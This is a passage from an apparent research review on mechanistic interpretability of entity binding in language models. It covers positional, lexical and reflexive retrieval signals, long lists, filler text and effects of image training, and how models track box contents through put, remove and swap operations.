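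The similar steps and layers support the claim that the model uses the *same procedure* for the two datasets, but the different subspaces count against the claim that it uses the *same code*. It is still unknown whether it uses the *same components*, since two tasks can use different heads in the same layer. The difference in code is striking because the tasks are so similar. In both, the same model has to identify what a character in a short story believes. If the code differs even here, there is little reason to assume that it would be the same for a belief and a list of boxes.

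Still, the comparison does not prove that the codes are incompatible. Prakash and colleagues don't give a figure for the overlap of the subspaces or report trying a pointer from one dataset in the other. A mask trained to use as few directions as possible can also omit directions that the model uses, as a learned subspace did in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Steele and colleagues show that subspaces can be quite different and still work in each other's place. They trained one eight-dimensional subspace to control beliefs stated in the text, and another to control beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. The two shared only about three dimensions, and even those were not closely aligned. Yet in models without instruction tuning, each subspace had between 74% and 97% of its usual effect when used on the other kind of belief. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from stated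 to inferred beliefs fell to 47%, while transfer in the other direction was 89%.

However, these subspaces hold the believed colour, not a pointer to it. They also controlled the model's answers about the cup's real colour. The shared component that Steele and colleagues found therefore corresponds most closely to the payload of an answer lookback, which two tasks may share simply because both end by naming a colour. The part of the model's state that selects between belief and reality was much less interchangeable. A subspace that switched answers to the believed colour had at most 28% of the matching subspace's effect when used to switch them to the real colour, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues suggest that this selector may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they did not test how it affects queries and keys.

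Zhou did transfer pointers, with more success. Zhou used only sentences about eating to estimate a vector that moves the model from one fact to another. After its length was adjusted, this vector worked almost as well for five other relations as vectors estimated from those relations themselves. But these were all lists of facts with a similar form. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences in between, the success rate fell from 84% to 45% in Qwen and from 36% to 14% in Llama. The format of a text may therefore affect the code more than its subject does, which could explain why CausalToM and BigToM differ.

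The difference could also reflect the extra decision in BigToM about whether a belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues suggest that a separate signal determines this choice and that a lookback then retrieves the corresponding word, but they caution that with only two candidates, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a general bias in the heads' queries. A direct test would be to insert the pointer from the story about Bob and Carla at the last token of Noor's story and see whether the model answers "oat milk". If it did, the two datasets would share a usable code despite the different subspaces. If whole vectors also failed to transfer, the case against a common code would be much stronger.

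## Retrieval from long lists of bound entities

The experiments on binding vectors and on stories about drinks mostly used two or three pairs. In lists this short, nearly every pair is either first or last, so an order code has few positions to distinguish. A model could do this and still be unable to find the eleventh of twenty pairs by order alone. The box task experiments used seven boxes, but according to *Mixing Mechanisms*, order of mention described the models' behaviour less faithfully there.

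Models also recall less as lists get longer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 30 open models lists that assign a one-word task to each entity. They measured the list length at which recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Pythia models reached this point at 3 to 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. Qwen2.5-3B, a newer model, reached it only at 24 pairs, the limit of the test.

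A model may find an answer differently in a longer list, even when it still answers correctly. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied this in *Mixing Mechanisms* using lists of up to 20 *groups*. A group is a clause that ties two or three entities together, such as "Tim loves tea".

### Three ways to point to an answer

When asked what Tim loves, a model needs a pointer at the end of the prompt that leads back to "tea", as in a lookback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information that the pointer could carry:

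- The *positional* signal gives the group's place in the list, such as "fourth group". This is the ordering ID.
- The *lexical* signal gives the word in the question, so the model looks for the group that contains "Tim".
- The *reflexive* signal points directly to the token "tea", wherever it is in the list.

The reflexive signal is useful because a token can only attend to earlier ones, though the signal seems redundant in a model that can already point to the answer. If the question is "What does Tim love?", the lexical signal works because "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list. The model can store a copy of "Tim" at "tea" as an address, then find "tea" by searching for "Tim".

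If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim". When the model processed the token "Tim" in the list, it had not yet read "tea", so that token cannot hold "tea" as an address. A search for "tea" would lead to "tea" itself. The order code would still work, because the model knows at "Tim" that this is the fourth group. If that code is unreliable, though, the model needs another route:

1. In the list, "tea" picks up a pointer to "Tim".
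2. The "tea" in the question finds the "tea" in the list and copies this pointer, which then moves to the last token.
3. An attention head at the last token follows the pointer back to "Tim" and copies the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this difference in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by blocking attention between particular tokens. In a version of the box task where the answer came before the queried word in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. In the version where the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the queried word from attending to any entity in the list at every layer. This fits the account, since the model can use the queried word itself as a lexical pointer but has to retrieve a reflexive pointer from the list.

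### Making the signals disagree

In an ordinary prompt, all three signals lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from the output which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which each signal predicts a different answer after an interchange intervention. In this example, each person loves the food or drink beside their name.

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
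|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer without intervention | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In the counterfactual prompt, the question is about Ann, who is in the second group and loves pie.

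- If the vector carries the positional signal, "second group", the model should answer "jam", because the second group in the original is Joe and jam.
- If it carries the lexical signal, "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original.
- If it carries the reflexive signal, a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", which is in Pete's group in the original.
- If it carries nothing relevant, the answer should still be "tea".

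In the full experiments, each signal could point to any place in the list.

### Order works at the ends of a list

With 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals explained many of the others, and their relative importance depended on the answer's position in its group. In groups of three, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument, the model relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer was the first entity, mainly on the lexical signal when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle one.

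Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups close to the one that the positional signal indicated, and they became rarer with distance from it. The 20% figure therefore understates the influence of order, because it counts only exact matches. In the middle of a list, the positional signal seems to give only an approximate position. Activations from different middle groups also overlapped more than those from groups at the ends, which made it harder for a probe to identify a group's position.

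The effect in the middle of the list weakened gradually as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-group prompts. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with only ten groups. The model's accuracy on the task was above 98%, and they used only prompts it answered correctly, so wrong answers don't explain the weak middle. They recorded which pairs of prompts gave the predicted answer when patched in both directions, rather than averaging over all prompts. Only 24% of pairs did. They then searched for large sets of prompts that were almost all interchangeable in this way. The set they found consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups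 and the last one, while the six groups in between fell outside it. The two papers share an author and a task, so this is a replication with a different analysis, not fully independent evidence.

The interventions make the signals conflict, which doesn't happen in normal reading. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group that both signals indicated. An imprecise positional signal therefore doesn't have to cause mistakes, because it can narrow the search while the lexical or reflexive signal identifies the exact group.

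It is less clear whether this blurring explains the mistakes that models make without any intervention. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, about 80% of the errors that followed an intervention on CodeLlama-13B named an object one place away from the right one. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha examined ordinary errors in seven models and found that neighbours of the right answer were no more common than chance. An item's place in the list did help predict whether the model would get it wrong, but recall was best at the start and did not improve again at the end. Their prompts had 256 unrelated tokens between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last items, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test this.

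### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself

The example with Ann and Tim doesn't show what the copied vector held. The model would say "pie" after the intervention whether the vector held a reflexive pointer to "pie" or the finished answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the counterfactual answer to a word that the original prompt doesn't contain. If Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, a vector that holds the answer should make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" should not, because the word isn't in the original list.

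At the layer used in the main experiments, the model did not give the absent word, although it had readily given the counterfactual answer when that word was in the list. When the researchers copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval had begun, the model did give the absent word, so it does not suppress every answer that is missing from the prompt. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer to the word. With no word to point to, the model relied on the positional signal and showed that signal's tendency to select a neighbouring group.

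### A formula for the mixture

To describe how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group $i$ in a list of $n$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The positional term is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive terms are *one-hot*, meaning that each raises the score of one group and leaves the rest alone. Their weights depend on which group they indicate. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in the list:

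$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This example uses the list with Ann and Tim, where $i_P=2$, $i_L=1$ and $i_R=3$, with illustrative weights $w_{\text{pos}}=5$, $w_{\text{lex}}=1$ and $w_{\text{ref}}=2$ that do not come from a fitted model. With $\sigma=1$, the bell curve has a height of 0.242 one place from its centre, so the score for "pie" is $5\times0.242+2=3.21$. The table compares this wide curve with a narrow one.

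| Answer | Score, $\sigma=1$ | Probability | Score, $\sigma=0.4$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale (lexical) | 2.21 | 0.21 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| jam (positional) | 1.99 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 0.92 |
| pie (reflexive) | 3.21 | 0.58 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| tea (no signal) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The weights are the same in both cases. A narrower bell curve is taller, so the positional signal is stronger than the reflexive signal when precise and weaker when spread out. The fitted curve for Gemma-2-2B is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

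To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in lists of 20 groups, and averaged the model's probabilities within each combination. They fitted the parameters on 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the musicians task, by the answer's position in its group.

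| Account of retrieval | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional signal only, spread out | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional signal only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

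On average, the full formula scores 0.95, while an account in which the model always picks the exact group the positional signal indicates scores 0.44. Giving every group the same probability scores higher, at 0.50. This comparison understates how well positional retrieval does, because the exact account gives no probability to neighbouring groups. A spread-out positional signal alone averages about 0.76, so much of the improvement over the exact account comes from letting the positional signal be imprecise. The rest comes from the other two signals.

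The formula is a simple sum, so it also leaves out some interactions between the signals. The lexical signal had a stronger effect when it pointed near the positional signal and a weaker one when it pointed near the reflexive signal. The formula still fits the averages well, but the researchers averaged over many prompts, so the score of 0.95 measures how well it predicts typical behaviour rather than individual answers.

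### What filler text does

Real documents seldom list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups in the box task. The filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", contained nothing to track.

In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture changed little even when filler made the prompt ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on order, but the order code also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the order code had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

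The researchers suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of a long text. It is probably not the whole explanation, because *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks already have a U-shaped bias towards the beginning and end of a prompt. These networks have not learned to bind anything, so the bias can't come from binding signals. It is the same with or without rotary position embeddings. Chowdhury derives it from the rule that tokens attend only to earlier tokens, which favours the start, and from the residual connections, which favour the final token. Training might build binding signals on top of this bias, which would give them a similar shape, but neither paper tests this.

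Filler can also reduce recall without making models confuse one pair with another. When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 unrelated tokens after the list, models recalled even a single pair less often, with a median drop of 14 percentage points across 12 models. The filler roughly halved the list length at which recall fell to half its single-pair level when that level was measured without filler, but hardly changed it when the level was measured with the same filler. A model that fails on a long document may therefore have lost access to the facts in general, not just mixed up which fact belongs to whom.

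### A common mixture across tasks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in ten tasks, including drinks in containers, objects in rooms, sports, laboratory experiments and entries in a Python dictionary. These cover a wider range of subjects than most earlier studies of binding. Randomly varying the wording of each group did not change the result in the two tasks where they tried it. The layer at which retrieval starts was also consistent across tasks within a model.

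The nine models come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and have between 2 and 72 billion parameters, but the researchers tested all nine on only two of the ten tasks, boxes and musicians. They tested only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. Every task gives the model a list of entity groups built from a template, then a question that names every entity in one group except the answer. The tasks don't directly test chains of lookups or outdated beliefs. *Slot Machines* suggests that newer frontier models may also bind differently.

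The ten tasks provide good evidence that a model uses the same procedure across tasks, but they don't establish that it uses the same code. The researchers exchanged vectors only between prompts of the same task, and they fitted the formula separately for each combination of model and task. Two tasks could mix order, words and direct pointers in the same proportions while storing each signal in different directions.

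The mixture also makes it harder to describe binding as one abstract code. Only the positional signal is independent of the words involved, as a binding ID has to be. A lexical pointer encodes the queried word, and a reflexive pointer encodes the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's transfer from shapes to capitals used three pairs, few enough for the positional signal to work well. The same transfer might fail for the tenth pair of twenty, where the model depends more on signals tied to particular words. If so, models could use a general routine for short lists and the ends of long ones, and supplement it with retrieval that depends on content.

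### Training on images changes the mixture

The balance between signals also depends on a model's training data. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small 12-layer transformer on a task about coloured shapes. A prompt might list a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. When asked about "red", the model should answer "item A".

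Training began with text containing up to eight objects, which the model learned perfectly. Images then replaced the text descriptions of the shapes, still with no more than eight objects, and text was later mixed back in. The final test used text with up to 32 objects. Some versions also trained with *noise tokens*, which the model could not attend to but which moved the pairs further apart.

| Training | Average accuracy beyond eight objects |
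|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, then more noise tokens | 83.6% |

Buzeta and colleagues used the same kind of conflicting prompts as Gur-Arieh and colleagues to find out what had changed. The text-only model relied almost entirely on the positional signal. It passed the red circle's position in the list to both the question and "item A", then matched the two, a shortcut that worked for the list lengths it was trained on. A probe could not recover a shape's colour from the shape's token, so the model had apparently never combined "red" and "circle".

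After training on images, the model relied mainly on the lexical signal, which Buzeta and colleagues call *symbolic*. It now copied the colour to the shape's token, then found the item using either the colour or the shape, depending on the random starting weights and the image encoder. The researchers suggest that the model has to match content because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help identify the answer. The model kept using the new strategy when it went back to text.

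The comparison with noise tokens doesn't isolate the effect of images as cleanly as the table suggests. Images take up many tokens, so the noise was meant to test whether the model had simply adapted to longer inputs. But according to the paper's appendix, the model trained on images started from the one trained with noise, and it was also trained to match colours to shapes before it was given any images. The rise from 57.5% to 69.5% therefore reflects both images and extra training. The change of strategy is stronger evidence that images had an effect, since the model trained with noise alone still relied mostly on position.

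Full-sized models show signs of a similar shift. In three generations of Qwen, the version that can read images had a higher ratio of lexical to positional retrieval on text than the text-only version. The later abstract of *Seeing to Generalize* adds InternLM 3 as a fourth family. The table compares the Qwen ratios with accuracy on a text task that requires two lookups. Buzeta and colleagues ran this task on lists of up to 400 facts of each kind.

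| Generation | Ratio, text-only | Ratio, with images | Accuracy, text-only | Accuracy, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

Qwen3 had the largest change in both the ratio and accuracy. The ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, but of those two, only Qwen2.5 improved in accuracy. The two versions of each model may differ in other parts of their training, so training on images is only one possible cause of these changes.

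The small transformer gives the clearer result. Its architecture and the text questions stayed the same, but it retrieved the answers differently after seeing images. Two tasks may therefore rely on the same signal because training rewarded the same strategy in both, and further training can change that strategy. The change carried over from images to text, which suggests that the model used some of the same mechanisms for both. However, both formats posed the same problem, and the model had more practice with text afterwards.

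## Entities whose attributes change during a text

In most of the texts described so far, statements stay true throughout, so a model can answer by going back to the right sentence. This doesn't work when objects move. After "Move the apple in Box A to Box B", the prompt still contains the sentence that put the apple in Box A, and the model still has the activations it computed for that sentence. A transformer can't correct those activations, because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. It can only store new information at a later token and give that priority over the old binding when it answers.

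Old bindings interfere with retrieving the current one. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art". When they asked for the latest value, average accuracy fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. In a wider set of 54 models, 56% of the errors were earlier values of the same category, and only 0.2% were values that had never appeared.

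### Two ways to follow a story

Here is a short version of the box task: "The apple is in Box A, the peach is in Box B, the jar is in Box C. Put the watch into Box B. Move the apple in Box A to Box B. Remove the peach from Box B. Box B contains the". The right answer is the watch and the apple.

One strategy is to update a record of all the boxes after every sentence.

| After | Box A | Box B | Box C |
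|---|---|---|---|
| The description | apple | peach | jar |
| PUT the watch | apple | peach, watch | jar |
| MOVE the apple | empty | peach, watch, apple | jar |
| REMOVE the peach | empty | watch, apple | jar |

The model would then only have to read the answer off the last row. But each row depends on the one above it, and the model has to keep track of every box before the question identifies one.

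In the other strategy, the model waits until the question mentions Box B, then looks up every sentence about that box, collects the peach, the watch and the apple, and drops the peach because it was removed. It never represents the rows of the table, and it can do the lookups in parallel. This works because each operation specifies an object and where it ends up, so the last sentence about an object determines its location.

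"Swap the contents of Box A and Box B" is harder because it doesn't name the objects, and its effect depends on what the boxes hold at that moment. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks such updates by analogy with programming. Setting a variable to a stated value (x = 2) is easier than computing its new value from the old one (x = x + 3), which is easier than swapping two variables. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well when the text stated the new values. On the two harder kinds of update, their performance fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

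### No running record before the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested which strategy models use on the full box task. They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B (a Llama 2 model trained further on code) and Llama-3.1-70B, but most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B.

If the model kept a running record, the activations at the end of the prompt might contain the contents of every box. For each of the 100 objects in the dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which box, if any, held the object, using the activations at the final "the". For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes trained only to predict whether an object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. By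 the last token, then, the model has largely determined what is in the queried box, but the contents of the others are hard to read from its activations.

The model could still keep a record at earlier tokens and bring only the relevant part to the end. Tang and colleagues also probed the box label in each operation for that box's contents so far. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right 13% of the time when they reported an object as present, and they found 29% of the objects that were there. For probes at the final "the", these figures were 57% and 63%. But the probes at the box labels read only the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers, where order codes are clearest.

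Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel at the last token. The earlier contents of the box and its final contents were readable in about the same layers. If the model had worked through the operations one at a time after the question, from layer to layer, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers.

CodeLlama-13B tracks changes poorly, which limits how much its mechanism can explain. When one operation affected the queried box, the model gave the complete contents in only 13% of cases, excluding empty boxes. The circuit experiments used prompts for which its first predicted word was correct. Llama-3.1-70B, given two worked examples in the prompt, was correct in 91% of cases after one relevant operation and 57% after seven. The probes of Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, although their prompts contained no examples.

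Probes can easily mislead on this kind of task. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to read objects' locations from Qwen2.5-7B after every sentence of simple stories. A linear probe on the activations at the end of a sentence was right 42% of the time. A decoder that could carry information from sentence to sentence, and that applied a fixed rule that objects move with whoever holds them, reached 98.1%. But the same decoder reached 98.5% using only the input embeddings of each sentence, which the model had not yet processed, so the decoder had done the tracking itself.

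Some evidence suggests that a newer model does carry part of the state forward. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave gemma-4-26b a starting arrangement of objects followed by two swaps. They then replaced the activations for the line describing the second swap with those from a history that differed only in the first swap. The line's words were the same in both histories, so this should have changed nothing unless the activations also held information about earlier events.

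After the transplant, the answers matched the other history's outcome in 28% to 59% of cases across the six versions of the task, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers wrote the original activations back instead. The transplant raised the match rate in every version, by 8 to 40 percentage points. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time, so the edit had not simply replaced the text. These swaps name locations rather than objects, which may make a model more likely to keep track of changes as it reads.

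Models can also learn a proper tracking procedure if they train on such problems. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned models to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements into one, then merge the results, and so on. This way, eight rearrangements take three rounds instead of eight consecutive steps. Some models also used a shortcut that ruled out half of the possible orders early. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models in their experiments had less need for such a procedure because the operations named the objects.

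### Adding an object reuses the order code

A PUT is the simplest change because it adds a binding without changing the existing ones. Tang and colleagues used prompts in which the queried box held one object from the description and one from a later PUT, and traced the heads that promoted each object. Both objects depended on four groups of heads like those in the static circuit. These heads pass along an object's position and use it to copy the object.

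The two circuits shared many heads in the two groups that act at the last token, but few in the two groups that act at the box labels. The researchers then replaced one group at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit. In CodeLlama-13B, this worked best for the earliest group, even though the circuits shared few heads there. The circuits evidently use different heads in that group to do the same job, linking an object to its box.

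In both CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, a subspace trained to redirect the model to another object in the description worked equally well for PUT objects, and vice versa. Descriptions and PUT operations therefore use the same procedure and the same order code, but share only some components.

### Removing an object suppresses its name

To study removal, Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit (the model's score for it as the next word) with and without a REMOVE sentence in the prompt. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores, possibly because it made the task clearer. The removed object's score rose much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence described removing an object from a box that the question was not about.

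The researchers then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as never present, present or removed. In "Remove the peach from Box B", a probe could read the removal at both "peach" and "B", and somewhat better at "B". To find out which signal the model uses, they erased this information from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at one of the two tokens. If the rows of $W$ are the probe's weight vectors and $W^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the edit is

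$$\mathbf{h}^{*}=(I-W^{+}W)\mathbf{h}$$

which makes $W\mathbf{h}^{*}=0$ and leaves the probe nothing to read. Erasing the information at "peach" in early layers made the model list the peach again. Erasing it at "B" did not bring the peach back, even when the researchers edited many layers at once.

The removal tag that affects the answer is thus at the object's name. In effect, it means "no peach" rather than "no peach in Box B". This shortcut always gives the right answer in the original dataset because each object is in only one box, so accuracy on that dataset could not have revealed it.

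A MOVE appears to combine the two operations. It adds a removal tag at the object's name and a code at the destination's label that marks the object as present there. A removal tag that applied everywhere would also suppress the object in its new box, so the presence code must outweigh the tag there, but the experiments don't show how.

If removal does not depend on the box, models should make mistakes whenever the object's name is still a correct answer elsewhere. Tang and colleagues tested three such cases, with 300 prompts each. The table shows how often each model wrongly omitted the object, and how often nullifying the tag at the object's name restored the object to the answer. The repair rates are for the layer that worked best.

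| Case | CodeLlama-13B: dropped | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: dropped | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

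The pills are the clearest test. The instruction about the hat is odd, and a person might also assume the writer got the box number wrong and remove the hat from Box 3. The pill example doesn't have this ambiguity, yet both models often dropped the wrong pill, and erasing the tag usually fixed the error.

Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when the text put the peach back, so a later PUT can override the tag in this model. Erasing the tag fixed 50% of its errors, but there were only a handful. CodeLlama-13B failed often, and erasing the tag seldom helped, probably because the model also has to work out that the PUT came after the REMOVE.

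Removal seems to make little use of the order code that PUT relies on. The researchers transplanted activations from a REMOVE sentence so that a different object would be suppressed if the tag worked by position. The answer changed as predicted in at most about 15% of cases. Objects removed from irrelevant boxes showed a similar fall in rank in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they examined, so the shortcut is probably not specific to CodeLlama-13B.

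### Redirecting the lookup after a swap

Oh and Demberg studied swaps. In their basic prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of Box R and Box S are then swapped, and the question is what Box R contains. Box R and the rabbit start with binding ID 0, Box S and the sock with ID 1, and Box T and the toy with ID 2.

A model that updated its record at the swap would pair the sock with Box R straight away. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the objects keep their IDs, and that the swap changes only which ID the question leads to. They call this *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*. Let $\rho_{i,j}$ be the effect of swapping pairs $i$ and $j$ on the ID that a question starts from. It exchanges those two IDs and leaves any other ID $m$ unchanged:

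$$\rho_{i,j}(i)=j,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(j)=i,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(m)=m$$

When asked about Box R, the model starts from ID 0, which the swap changes to ID 1, and retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock. In lookback terms, the swap changes the pointer but not the addresses.

Interchange interventions on 300 examples in Gemma2-9B supported this account. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had stored new pairs at the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through its new box. Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about the queried box, rather than answers about the other boxes, so the model is unlikely to have made a full update at that token. It could still have spread an update over other tokens.

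Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the heads involved and divided these heads into five groups, using the static circuit as a guide.

1. *Binding anchor* heads write information about a box at its label.
2. *Swap position transmitter* heads carry that information through the swap sentence.
3. *Position updater* heads use it to attend to the right earlier box.
4. *Dereferencer* heads, at the final colon, read the resulting ID and pass it on.
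5. *Answer retriever* heads, also at the final colon, attend to the right object and copy it.

Removing heads that contributed little left 38 of the model's 672 heads. These included 17 dereferencers but only one swap position transmitter and no binding anchors, perhaps because the residual stream already held the information those heads would have added. The 38 heads alone scored 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 0.34, about what guessing among three objects would give.

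The dereferencers turned out to control where the model looks. When the researchers replaced only the attention pattern of these heads with one from a prompt that required the other position, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. The next question was whether they choose the position by comparing binding IDs. For each head and each ID, the researchers averaged the query vectors at the colon over 100 prompts, and likewise the key vectors at the boxes and objects. With $\mu(k)$ as the average for ID $k$, the directions that turn ID $i$ into ID $j$ are

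$$\Delta^{Q}(i\to j)=\mu^{Q}(j)-\mu^{Q}(i),\qquad \Delta^{K}(i\to j)=\mu^{K}(j)-\mu^{K}(i)$$

Adding $\Delta^{Q}$ to the query should send attention to the tokens with ID $j$. Exchanging the two IDs in the keys and leaving the query alone should do the same. If the query and the original tokens' keys both change to $j$, they match again and the effect should disappear. To measure the shift, the researchers added up the attention $M_k$ on all tokens with ID $k$ and computed

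$$\Delta R=\left[\log\frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{edited}}-\left[\log\frac{M_j}{M_i}\right]_{\text{original}}$$

The table gives the averages over 300 examples in Gemma2-9B. The third column converts $\Delta R$ into a factor, and the fourth shows how far the logits moved towards the object with ID $j$.

| Edit | $\Delta R$ | Attention ratio multiplied by | Change in logits | Most-attended ID switched |
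|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 14 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys | 2.08 | 8 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.9 | 1.57 | 12% |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 6% |

The two edits cancelled each other almost completely in the attention, which is good evidence that these heads match IDs. They cancelled less completely in the logits, so the edits probably also affect the answer in some other way. Changing the keys only at the boxes shifted attention by 1.92 but hardly changed the answer, while changing them only at the objects changed both the attention and the answer. This makes sense if the answer retrievers copy from the object and not from the box.

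The evidence for ID matching is weaker in the other models. In Gemma3-12B, the query edit had a $\Delta R$ of only 0.26, about a tenth as large. In Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, the key edit worked, but adding the query edit did not cancel its effect, leaving shifts of 1.69 and 0.98. The circuits found in these three models still recovered most or all of the full model's accuracy, so the models may share the steps but choose the address differently.

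### Different operations, different uses of binding IDs

Oh and Demberg cite Tang and colleagues in support of their account, and the two papers agree that the models settle the answer mainly after the question appears and leave the original bindings in place. The mechanisms differ because the operations differ. A PUT or a REMOVE names an object, which the model can add to the candidates or suppress, and the removal tag affects which words the model can output. A swap names only boxes, so the model has to change where it looks for the answer, which the rebinding circuit does by selecting an address.

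A conflict could arise with several swaps. Suppose that, after Box R and Box S exchange their items, Box S and Box T do the same. To find what Box T now holds, the model has to trace the item back from T to S through the later swap, then from S to R through the earlier one:

$$\rho_{0,1}(\rho_{1,2}(2))=\rho_{0,1}(1)=0$$

ID 0 is the rabbit, which is correct. Applying the swaps in the opposite order gives ID 1, the sock. A model that gathers both swaps in parallel must therefore also combine them in the right order. In one experiment, Oh and Demberg added a second swap, but only as a distractor.

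Dai and Fan tested longer chains. When gemma-4-26b had to answer immediately, it always located a moved object after one swap, but succeeded in only 88% to 94% of cases after two swaps and 40% to 75% after three or four. It could still report the last swap every time, so it had trouble combining the events, not finding them in the text. Written reasoning largely overcomes this limit. In 12 of 13 models that can work with or without it, reasoning increased the number of swaps they could follow, with a median gain of 4.6 times.

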